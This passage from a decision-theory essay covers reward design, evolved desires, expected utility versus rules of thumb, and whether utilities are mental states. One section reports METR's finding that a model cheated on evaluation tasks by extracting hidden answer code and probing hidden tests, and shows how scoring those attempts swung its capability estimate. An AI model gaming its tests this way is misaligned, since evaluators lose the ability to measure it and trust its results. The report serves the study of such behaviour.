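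The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number from −1 to 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. A lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. For each reward function, they used whichever learning rate and exploration rate worked best among those they tried, so a poor result was unlikely to be due to bad settings. These were the rewards that led to the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
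|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While it is hungry, an animal with these rewards receives 0.04 less when it is thirsty than when it is not, although thirst does not appear in the fitness function. The researchers left the bottom row out when they measured this penalty because the animal was so rarely free of hunger. Many reward functions produced fitter animals than any function that depended on hunger alone, and all of these better functions penalized thirst. Animals that received a positive reward for eating and zero otherwise did very poorly.

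Presumably the penalty helped because an animal rewarded only for eating learns nothing useful about water until it has drunk, crossed the grid and eaten. With the penalty, drinking improves its reward at once. An agent that already knew the layout and could calculate the best plan for its whole life wouldn't need this help. It could maximise expected fitness directly, and by definition no other objective would give it a higher expected fitness.

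Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties improved on having none. Some reward functions kept the animal free of thirst for much longer than the best one did, but it ate less. These animals did well on the function they were maximising but poorly on fitness, which the researchers cared about, much like the cleaner that dumps dirt. The penalty is useful in this particular world because thirsty animals can't eat. If they could, it would send them to the water for no benefit.

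In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis advise designers to treat the choice of an agent's internal rewards as a problem in its own right, and to choose the rewards that best serve the designer's own goals. Copying those goals into the agent is one option, but it may not be the best one for an agent with limited abilities.

Investors face a similar choice when they appoint a manager. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, argue that when performance measurement is asymmetric, investors may do better with a manager whose preferences between, say, profit and social impact differ from their own. The usual advice is to find a manager who shares the investors' preferences. Here the reason to choose an agent with different aims is the way performance is measured, not the agent's limits.

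### Fitness and evolved desires

The simulated animal had designers who decided what counted as fitness. Real animals have no designer, but natural selection similarly links their desires to reproduction. Animals whose desires led them to leave more offspring passed those desires on, even if the animals did not want offspring as such.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues collect evidence of how indirect the link can be. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. According to the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, exploring is rewarding only because the animal has learned to associate it with relief from hunger, pain or some other bodily need. But children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could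 have learned much of an association. Learned rewards also lose their appeal if they stop leading to food, but exploration doesn't.

Singh and his co-authors conclude that evolution built in the desire to explore because exploring contributed to reproductive success. They see this desire as differing from hunger only in degree, since exploring contributes to survival less directly than eating does, through whatever the animal happens to find.

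Evolution can also favor attitudes to risk that don't maximize the expected number of offspring. Suppose a species of insect breeds once a year and then dies. Some inherit a preference for laying eggs on high ground, where each leaves 1.5 surviving young on average. Others prefer the riverbank, where each leaves 4 in a dry year and 0.5 in a flood year. The two kinds of year are equally likely, so the riverbank has the higher expected number of young, 2.25 against 1.5.

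If each stretch of the bank floods independently, about half of the riverbank insects do well every year. Their numbers multiply by about 2.25 annually, and they soon outnumber the insects on high ground. But if the whole bank floods at once, the riverbank insects multiply by 4 × 0.5 = 2 over a dry year and a flood year, while those on high ground multiply by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. After ten dry years and ten floods, the riverbank insects have multiplied by about 1,000 and the others by about 3,300.

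In the second case, the type with the higher average logarithm of offspring predominates in the long run. Bernoulli proposed the same formula for money, but here it follows from multiplication over generations, without any assumption about satisfaction. The insects that prefer high ground needn't calculate anything, or even be able to represent a flood.

Biologists use fitness to explain why animals have the desires they have. Nobody chose it as a performance measure for animals, and explaining a desire doesn't establish what the animal should pursue. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children may leave no descendants and still get exactly the life they want, and it would be odd to say that they had failed. Russell and Norvig accordingly judge a person's rationality, unlike a machine's, by success from her own point of view, because she has desires of her own.

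Evolved desires can still serve people badly by their own standards. Someone who wants to be healthy may also have a strong appetite for sugar, which presumably helped her ancestors when sweet food was scarce. The appetite conflicts with her desire to be healthy, and she can regret it without caring about her reproductive success.

### How the judge's standard changes the score

A performance measure depends on what its author wants to know. In 1995, Russell and Norvig suggested that a measure for a vacuum cleaner might give the highest marks to an agent that cleans quietly and efficiently and also finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. They also pointed out that the period matters, because counting only the dirt collected in the first hour favours machines that start fast, even if they do little for the rest of the day.

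A recent evaluation of a language model shows how much can depend on such decisions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

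The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small example shows why the figures come in this order. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves five within the rules, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if we discard the three tasks it cheated on (five successes out of seven), and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR's estimates differ by much more, partly because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

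METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Scored this way, Sol came out roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This method suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do a job as instructed. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so the lower figure could underestimate its ability. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives credit for getting past the scorer, which is an ability METR did not set out to measure. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

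OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. We can't tell from the scores whether Sol computes anything like a utility function, or which outcomes such a function would rank highest. We would expect a system that had learned to pursue high scores to cheat, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

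## Whether maximising expected utility requires calculating it

Suppose a woman is about to walk to work and the forecast gives some chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that lowers her utility by 1 unit whether or not it rains. Getting soaked lowers it by 5, and the umbrella keeps her completely dry.

| | Cost if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | Expected cost if the chance of rain is p |
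|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the umbrella | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves it at home | 5 | 0 | 5p |

Leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected loss when 5p is more than 1, where p is the chance of rain, so she should carry it whenever p is above 0.2.

But she has never done this sum. Her mother taught her to take an umbrella when the forecast is above 20%, and she has done so ever since. Every morning she makes the choice with the highest expected utility, although she has never asked herself how bad it would be to get wet.

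"She maximises expected utility" can mean three different things:

- *A standard of rightness.* Her choice is right if no alternative has a higher expected utility.
- *An as-if description.* She chooses as someone who maximised expected utility would choose.
- *A decision procedure.* She decides by working out the expected utilities and taking the option with the highest.

Her choices meet the standard and fit the description even though she doesn't use the procedure, so neither the standard nor the description implies that anyone calculates. The standard also applies to people who fall short of it. A man with the same utilities who never carries an umbrella chooses wrongly on mornings when rain is likely, and he neither calculates nor behaves as if he did. Using the procedure doesn't guarantee good choices, because someone who multiplies 5 by 0.3 and gets 0.15 will leave the umbrella at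 home when she should take it.

Thoma similarly distinguishes between using the theory to judge whether someone acted rationally and using it to reach a decision. She points out that the theory could be a good standard but a bad guide if most people are bad at determining expected utilities and do better with simpler rules.

### When the stakes change

One week the woman has to carry the only copy of a manuscript to work, and a soaking would mean a loss of 50. She should carry the umbrella whenever 50p is more than 1, so the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If the chance of rain is 10% and she follows her rule, she will leave the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of 5. Someone who recalculates will take it, with a loss of 1.

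Suppose that, over many days, the forecasts are accurate and the chance of rain is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever that chance exceeds t carries it on a fraction 1 − t of days. On the other days, the chance of rain averages t/2. If carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1 and a soaking lowers it by s, she loses an average of (1 − t) + s·t²/2 per day.

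| Average daily cost | A soaking costs 5 | A soaking costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates the threshold | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Carries the umbrella above 20% | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Always carries the umbrella | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a soaking reduces utility by 5, the rule does exactly as well as calculating. When a soaking reduces utility by 50, the rule loses almost twice as much utility as calculating does. Always carrying the umbrella does slightly worse than calculating in the first case and almost as well in the second. So a crude rule can do better than a finely tuned one after the stakes change.

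The woman could have a separate rule for days when she carries paper, but somebody would have had to foresee those days and work out the 2%. She could also learn from experience if the manuscript were easy to replace. Under her old rule, it rains on about one in ten of the days when she leaves the umbrella at home, so she would soon notice the problem. Calculation is most useful when the stakes change in a way that no existing rule covers and a single mistake would do too much harm to justify learning by trial and error.

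### Friedman and Savage's defence

In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage used expected utility theory to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose someone pays £120 to insure against a 1% chance of losing £10,000, although the average loss is only £100. She also pays £1 for a ticket with a one-in-two-million chance of winning £1 million, although the average payout is 50p. The theory can explain both purchases if, for her, losing £10,000 is more than a hundred times as bad as losing £120, and winning the prize is more than about two million times as good as losing £1 is bad. Friedman and Savage therefore proposed a utility curve for wealth that flattens over some stretches and steepens over others.

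Friedman and Savage expected most readers to object that nobody consults a wiggly utility curve before buying a lottery ticket. Starmer quotes their reply at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004). They claimed only that, in a particular class of decisions, people choose as though they knew the odds and had worked out the expected utility of each option. They thought the hypothesis should be judged only by whether it predicts those decisions accurately enough, not by whether people say they calculate or whether psychologists can find evidence that they do.

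In a passage that Mises Wire quotes and criticises, Friedman compares this to predicting the shots of an expert billiard player. We could predict them very well by supposing he knows the complicated formulas for the balls' best directions of travel, even if he knows no such formulas and learned to play by practising.

The umbrella example suggests a limit to this defence. An observer who watched the woman for a year could infer that a soaking is five times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella, and would predict her choices perfectly. If he then learned that a soaking would be ten times as bad as usual that week, he would predict a threshold of 2%, which would be right for someone who calculates but wrong for her. Friedman and Savage could reply that the week with the manuscript belongs to a different class of decisions. But economists often want to predict what people will do after a price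 or a law changes, when it can matter how people decide.

If people don't calculate, something else must make their choices fit the theory. In 1952, Friedman and Savage argued, as indirect evidence, that the axioms are so appealing that readers would not deliberately violate them, which is some reason to suppose that people tend not to. Starmer objects that this assumes people rarely act against principles they accept, and he cites evidence that they often do. Tversky and Kahneman found that people's choices changed with the wording of the options, though almost everyone would agree that wording shouldn't matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% preferred the certain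 option. When a second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which means the same thing, only 22% chose it.

Competition might lead some agents to act as if they maximised expected utility, even if they don't calculate it. Friedman argued in 1953 that firms whose strategies are far from maximising profit tend to go out of business, so the survivors behave roughly as if they maximised it, however they make their decisions. Starmer thinks something similar could happen to individuals in some markets. For example, people typically demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but this gap tends to shrink as they gain experience of certain kinds of auction. He still considers the argument tenuous without better evidence that markets push people's behaviour towards expected utility theory in particular.

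### Whether a model should describe how people decide

Economists who thought that expected utility theory predicted badly often responded by changing the formula. In prospect theory, a person transforms the probabilities and the outcomes, multiplies each transformed outcome by its transformed probability, and adds up the products. Its supporters present it as more realistic about human psychology. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, object that it requires even more calculation than the theory it was meant to improve on, and that very few people would defend it as an account of how anyone thinks. Both theories also assume that people know all their options and the possible outcomes of each, but someone buying a house or choosing a career knows only a tiny fraction of them.

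Berg and Gigerenzer want models that describe the steps people actually take. One candidate is the priority heuristic, which Gigerenzer developed with colleagues. For a choice between two gambles with prizes, it goes as follows:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble whose worst outcome is better.
2. If not, compare the chances of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
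3. If not, take the gamble with the larger best prize. If the best prizes are equal, take the one with the better chance of winning it.

In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes are $2,400 for the sure option and nothing for the gamble. They differ by far more than a tenth of $2,500, so the heuristic selects the certain $2,400. In the second choice, the worst outcome is nothing with either set of tickets, and its chances, 66% and 67%, are too close for the difference to count. The heuristic therefore selects the gamble with the larger prize, $2,500. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can fit this pair of choices, and the heuristic produces it without using any utilities.

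Berg and Gigerenzer also distinguish between fitting data and predicting it. With five parameters fitted to the data, a later version of prospect theory matched 99% of the majority's choices among 100 pairs of gambles. With its parameters fixed in advance, it predicted only 75% of majority choices, while the priority heuristic, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted 85%. By Friedman and Savage's test, this favours the heuristic. It is weaker evidence that people follow the three steps, because a model can predict choices well without describing how people make them.

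Moscati (2023) argues in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* that the priority heuristic, like expected utility theory, is implausible as a description of thinking. Against expected utility theory, he notes that people struggle with much simpler sums, and he doubts that they can even put a number on how satisfying each outcome would be. The priority heuristic also requires calculation. It isn't meant to apply when one gamble's average payoff is at least twice the other's, because people then simply take the gamble with the higher average. So a person would have to work out both averages to decide whether to use the heuristic, and then calculate a tenth of the largest prize to apply it. Moscati adds that introspection gives no sign of these steps, and that experiments contradict the heuristic's assumption that people ignore all the outcomes between the worst and the best.

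Simpler rules are easier to follow but explain less. For example, "choose the gamble with the best worst outcome" doesn't account well for the choices people make in experiments.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, a person might avoid the arithmetic by ranking the options and taking the one she prefers most. Moscati replies that this works only if her preferences are complete, transitive and stable, and people's preferences often aren't. For instance, people may reverse their preference between two gambles when asked in a different way.

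Moscati concludes that all these models are as-if models, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks an invented mechanism can still help economists organise what they know about choices, work out how a change in preferences would affect behaviour, and repair a model that has failed.

Someone could reply that people do the calculations unconsciously. Moscati thinks this is only a more convoluted way of saying that they behave as if they calculated, because the only support for it would come from the choices it is supposed to explain. But choices don't seem to be the only possible evidence, since researchers can also record which pieces of information people look up, in what order, and how long they take. Berg and Gigerenzer cite a 1989 review of studies that traced decisions in this way. The review found clear evidence of rules in which one feature can decide the choice regardless of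 the others, but found evidence of weighing and adding only in tasks with few options and few features. These findings don't show that the priority heuristic in particular is correct, but they do suggest that we can learn about how people decide from more than their choices.

### When calculating is a poor policy

In the umbrella example, someone who recalculates gains an average of 0.10 a day over someone who always carries the umbrella if a soaking has a disutility of 5, and only 0.01 if the disutility is 50. If checking the forecast and doing the sum is even a fifth as annoying as carrying the umbrella, she would do better to carry it every day. The effort of calculating counts against its expected utility, so maximising expected utility sometimes means not calculating it.

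But to find this out, we had to average over every possible forecast, which is harder than the sum she was trying to avoid. She could decide whether to calculate by working out the expected utility of doing so, but that also takes time, so she would first have to decide whether it was worth doing, and so on without end. If every rational decision had to result from a calculation, she could never start.

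The regress stops if she does something without calculating whether to do it. She might think for a minute out of habit, or stop when an option seems good enough. Such a step can still be right by the standard of expected utility, which doesn't require her to have checked. She can also use one calculation for many decisions. Spending an hour choosing a rule for when to carry an umbrella would be absurd for one walk to work, but may be worthwhile if she uses the rule for the next twenty years.

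In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Herbert Simon (1976) calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. (His "substantive" is unrelated to substantive readings of utility, on which utility measures something like pleasure or desire.) The woman with the 20% rule is substantively rational on ordinary days, but she is procedurally rational only if relying on her mother's rule is a sensible way to decide.

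Simon uses the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, he says, there is only one substantively rational solution. Procedural rationality concerns the method of finding it. For some problems, checking every possible solution is impractical. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from, and a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about two years. Simon sees no point in prescribing the best solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort. He thinks theorists of rationality should instead look for efficient ways of finding good solutions to such problems. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) had already proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with an agent whose behaviour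 suits the information and computing power that real organisms have.

Chess players can't calculate the best move either. According to Simon, experts rarely consider as many as 100 branches of the tree of possible moves. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, remember how to exploit them, and stop searching when they find a move that is good enough.

House-hunters can save effort in a similar way. By Berg and Gigerenzer's count, fully ranking N houses by K features takes K·N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 1,900 for 20 houses with ten features each. A buyer who first rules out everything under 2,000 square feet, and is left with five houses, needs only 100, though she may miss a smaller house she would have loved.

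Thinking harder can also make choices worse. In experiments Simon describes, people see a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are Xs and the rest are 0s, and earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time. Instead, almost everyone looks for a pattern and ends up predicting X about 70% of the time, which makes them right only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

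An agent who calculates expected utility still has to decide what to leave out. As Thoma explains, Savage meant the states in a decision problem to include everything relevant to the agent. Her sailing example has two states, a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one, but the person deciding would also care about money, among other things. Ten yes-or-no questions like whether the boat is seaworthy would produce 1,024 states. The philosopher James Joyce holds that it is rational to use a simplified version of the problem to the extent that one is justified in believing it would give the same answer as the full version. Thoma suggests that it may sometimes make sense to use the simplified version even if one is fairly certain that the answers differ, if its answer is close enough and it saves enough effort.

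Expected utility theory has particular trouble with facts that a person could work out but hasn't. Suppose someone offers you £10 for saying correctly within five seconds whether 8,051 is a prime number, and you lose £10 if you are wrong. It isn't prime, since it equals 83 × 97. On the usual version of the theory, an ideally rational agent gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it would be certain of winning by answering "not prime". A person who can't find the factors in time has to guess or decline, and the theory doesn't include the time and effort the arithmetic takes unless we add them.

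### Expected utility as advice

Even a person with plenty of time and a calculator might wonder what she would have to do to follow the advice to maximise expected utility. Realists about utility think utilities exist independently of the preferences they represent, for instance as strengths of desire. Constructivists think a utility function is only a numerical description of preferences that satisfy the axioms.

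Thoma explains why the advice is puzzling for a constructivist. If the tea drinker's preferences satisfy the axioms, then whichever option she prefers has the highest expected utility, so she only has to choose what she already prefers. If her preferences violate the axioms, she has no utility function to maximise.

Constructivists usually reply that the advice is to have coherent preferences, meaning ones that satisfy the axioms. Savage followed this advice himself. When he first saw a version of Allais's choices, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. As Starmer recounts, Savage saw that these preferences violated an axiom of his theory, but he still found the axiom compelling. He set aside the 89% chance of $500,000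 that both options in the first pair share, which reduced both pairs to a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. On reflection he preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second choice.

So the advice can change what someone does. But it didn't settle which choice Savage should reverse, since he would have been equally coherent if he had kept the second choice and taken the gamble in the first. He decided by consulting what he called his purely personal taste. Someone who rejects the axiom, as Allais did, has no reason to change either choice.

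A constructivist can also recommend calculation to people whose preferences are incomplete, as a way of extending those preferences to cases they can't judge directly. The tea drinker may be sure that a 0.6 chance of tea, with milk otherwise, is as good as a coffee. She may have no opinion about whether a lottery with a 0.5 chance of coffee, a 0.2 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of milk is better than a 0.45 chance of tea with milk otherwise. If we put milk at 0 and tea at 1, coffee is at 0.6, so the complicated lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 and the simple one 0.45. If she wants preferences that satisfy the axioms and doesn't want to revise the one she is sure of, she should prefer the complicated lottery.

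It is less clear how much people gain by being coherent. Berg and Gigerenzer wrote in 2010 that they knew of no studies showing that people who violate the axioms earn less, live shorter lives or are less happy. This matters to someone who wants coherence for its benefits, but Savage seems to have regarded his incoherent choices as mistakes in themselves.

For a realist, the advice has content whether or not a person's preferences satisfy the axioms. If utility is strength of desire, the woman can ask how much she wants to stay dry and how much she minds the umbrella, and calculate which option has the higher expected utility. She can also fail to maximise, for instance by leaving the umbrella at home out of laziness when taking it has the higher expected utility.

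A realist still has to explain why the woman should maximise her expected utility and not some other function of her utility. Thoma reports the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that if utility captures everything she cares about, it seems reasonable for her to choose by her best estimate of how much utility each option will bring. Pettigrew uses results by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to argue that her best estimate is the expected value, because for any estimate that weights the possibilities differently, another is closer to the truth whatever happens. Buchak thinks it can be rational to give less weight to gains one may not get. Someone with that view could accept Pettigrew's claim about estimates but deny that a person must choose by them.

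Thoma notes that the advice is also useful only to people who can tell what their utilities are, and it is doubtful how well anyone can. But rough knowledge is often enough. Suppose a soaking would lower the woman's utility by 10, but she thinks it would lower it by 5. She carries the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20%, though she should carry it above 10%. With the same spread of forecasts as before, she loses an average of 1.00 a day, compared with 0.95 if she knew her utilities perfectly. If the true loss from a soaking is 50 and she still thinks it is 5, she loses 1.80 a day, as she would by following her mother's rule, instead of 0.99.

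## Whether utilities are mental states or summaries of preference

The tea drinker's utilities are 0 for milk, 0.6 for coffee and 1 for tea. A realist thinks the 0.6 describes something in her mind, such as how much she wants coffee. A constructivist thinks it only records that she is indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of tea and a 0.4 chance of milk. People often confuse this dispute with another about whether preferences are mental judgements or dispositions to choose.

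Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other. Someone may sincerely judge that she would rather go to a show than stay at home. That judgement is a mental state, and she can have it even on an evening when she stays at home out of laziness. But it contains no number. If her judgements about lotteries satisfy the axioms, we can assign her a utility function, and a constructivist can accept that the judgements are in her mind while holding that the numbers are only our way of summarizing them.

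Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, take the opposite combination. They treat preferences as dispositions to behave in certain ways, but use "utilities" for degrees of desire in the everyday sense, which a person could have without acting on them.

Most writers give matching answers about preferences and utilities. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer understand both in terms of choice, and so does Thoma. The philosophers Daniel Hausman, Franz Dietrich and Christian List think both are mental. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, thinks preferences are dispositions that may or may not have a mental basis, and treats a utility function as an index of them.

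### The same choices from different utilities

Squaring the tea drinker's utilities changes coffee's to 0.36 and leaves milk's at 0 and tea's at 1. The squared utilities still match her preferences if we rank lotteries by the average of the utilities' square roots. Both sets of utilities therefore describe the same preferences, each with its own ranking rule.

| | Original description | Squared description |
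|---|---|---|
| Rule for ranking lotteries | Average utility | Average square root of utility |
| Value of a coffee | 0.6 | √0.36 = 0.6 |
| Value of a 0.5 chance of tea, otherwise milk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of a 0.5 chance of coffee, 0.2 of tea and 0.3 of milk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step from milk to coffee | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Step from coffee to tea | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Both descriptions fit every choice she could make among lotteries. But the larger step in utility is from milk to coffee in the original description and from coffee to tea in the squared one. If utility is strength of desire, the descriptions seem to conflict about what she wants, and we can't tell from her choices which is right. Instead of squaring, we could apply any increasing function to her utilities and still fit her choices, as long as the rule for ranking lotteries undoes that function before averaging.

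Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) uses a similar construction for belief. Suppose a friend has promised the tea drinker some tea but may forget and bring milk. She is 60% confident of getting tea, so she is indifferent between waiting for him and buying a coffee. We could instead measure her confidence on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 10 (certain), so that a probability p becomes 9p + 1. Her confidence is then 6.4 for tea and 4.6 for milk.

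To value an option on this scale, she multiplies each outcome's utility by her confidence in that outcome, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. Waiting comes to (6.4 × 1 − 1) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 5.4. The certain coffee comes to 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4, so she is still indifferent. But 6.4 and 4.6 add up to 11, which is more than the 10 she gives a certainty, so her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability.

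A representation can therefore fit someone's preferences without describing her mind. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is still a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who has always maximised expected utility, gets a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The representation theorem derives utilities from his preferences, so it assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

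One could object that no mind could be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this may be true, but the impossibility would follow from some law connecting desires with preferences, and the theorem doesn't contain one.

### Simplicity and arguments for averaging

A realist might say that the original description is more likely to be true because averaging utilities is simpler than averaging their square roots, and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. But von Neumann and Morgenstern practically defined utility as the quantity for which averaging works, so the rule naturally looks simple on their scale.

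Simplicity matters more when there is something besides choices to explain. Suppose the tea drinker says the step from milk to coffee feels larger to her than the step from coffee to tea. The original description fits both her choices and her report. If she says the opposite, the squared description fits better, even though its rule is more complicated. In the French experiment described earlier, students' choices between gambles and their direct comparisons of steps produced similar scales for money. This is some evidence that a single quantity lies behind both, though the students didn't seem to be taking plain averages.

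Independent arguments for maximising expected utility can also support the original description. If Pettigrew's argument for averaging is right, someone who really valued coffee at 0.36 and averaged the square roots of their values would choose badly.

Suppose she does value coffee at 0.36, and the satisfaction of her desires adds up from day to day. If she takes coffee every morning instead of an even chance of tea or milk, her total after 100 mornings is 36, while the gamble would probably have given her about 50. If we assume she isn't making this kind of mistake, coffee must be worth at least 0.5 to her.

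The arguments are about what a rational person would do, so we can use them to find out what the tea drinker wants only if she is rational in the way they require. The choices people make in Allais's problem suggest that many people aren't rational in this way. Someone who agrees with Buchak that caution can be rational may also deny that the tea drinker is making a mistake, at least if she faces the choice only once.

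### When two descriptions mean the same thing

The two descriptions may not disagree. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares degrees of belief with lengths. We normally measure planks in metres and add their lengths when we lay them end to end. We could instead give a plank of m metres the number 10ᵐ and multiply. A one-metre plank would then get 10 and a two-metre plank 100, and their product, 1,000, is the number for three metres. The planks are the same on either scale, so nobody needs to ask whether their lengths really add or really multiply.

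We have to rewrite any laws that involve length. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches. This is no longer true on the new scale, but once we change the formula to suit the scale, it describes the same spring.

Elliott proposes a test for when two theories of choice differ only in notation. A fixed formula must convert each quantity in one theory into its counterpart in the other, and back again. Each combination of beliefs and desires must also lead to the same preferences after the conversion. Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 passes this test.

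Elliott works mainly with degrees of belief, but the test also covers utilities, and the squared description passes it. Anyone who knows that coffee has a value of 0.36 and that the rule averages square roots can recover the original 0.6. So the squared description may attribute the same desires to her as the original does. The step from milk to coffee is still the larger one, provided we measure steps on the new scale by differences between square roots.

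So 0.36 and 0.6 conflict only if both numbers measure desire on the same scale, and something other than choices between lotteries has to establish that scale. The tea drinker's comparisons of steps could establish it. If nothing does, the two numbers describe the same state of mind, and a realist has no hidden fact to worry about.

Other pairs of descriptions fail the test. Suppose the tea drinker is only 50% confident that her friend will bring tea, but everything matters 1.2 times as much to her if he remembers and 0.8 times as much if he forgets. Waiting for him is worth 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A coffee is worth 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.6. She chooses exactly like someone who is 60% confident and whose desires don't depend on what her friend does.

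Here coffee has a utility of 0.72 if the friend remembers and 0.48 if he forgets, and no formula can turn a single utility of 0.6 into both values. By Elliott's test, this is a different state of mind. A constructivist sees two equally good summaries of the same preferences, while a realist thinks there is a fact about whether she is 50% or 60% confident, even if none of her choices between drinks could reveal it.

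Zynda considered the view that only the features shared by every successful representation are real. He concluded that, on this view, degrees of belief are purely ordinal, so a person can be more confident of rain than of snow, but there is no fact about how much more.

Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. A person offered a prize if she bets correctly hardly needs to think before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 over George W. Bush being an alien. She has to think a bit harder when choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in her confidence helps explain how long she takes. It may also explain why habit can decide between two bets that seem almost equally good. Desires appear to work similarly, since people dither over two jams they like about equally but not between jam and mustard.

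Elliott rejects the idea that a feature is real only if every scale for the same quantity shares it. Lengths can be combined by adding on the metre scale and by multiplying on another scale, but it is still meaningful to add lengths in metres.

### Defining desire by preference

A constructivist could try to connect utilities to desires by definition, so that wanting coffee to degree 0.6 just means having the preferences from which the theorem derives 0.6. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this proposal faces a problem whether it is about desire in the ordinary sense or gives the word a new meaning.

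If the claim that people maximise utility is about ordinary desires, it needs evidence, and some critics think the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although they save $10 either way. We could say that they enjoy a saving more when it is a larger share of the price. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of utility, utility is just whatever remains of preference once we have taken out belief, and the claim that people maximise it is trivial.

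The constructivist could claim only that the theorem's numbers are roughly right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, including later versions of prospect theory, approximate people's choices better. The constructivist could instead claim that the numbers would be right for anyone whose preferences satisfied the axioms, but nobody has evidence about the minds of such people. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which is hard to refute only because nobody has observed a perfect utilitarian.

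If the proposal instead gives "utility" a new meaning, evidence can't refute it. But then people who violate the axioms have no utilities in the new sense, and people who satisfy them maximise expected utility automatically. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of aged whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If the rest of his preferences are also those of a consistent puritan, he has maximised his utility in the new sense but not in the ordinary sense, because he has thrown away what he most wanted.

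A constructivist can accept this, because she takes the advice to maximise utility as advice to have coherent preferences. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the theorem doesn't justify that advice, because the advice is just to satisfy the axioms, which the theorem assumes. They seem right, but this shouldn't trouble someone who only wanted utilities as a compact summary of preferences. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped the theorem would explain what desires are.

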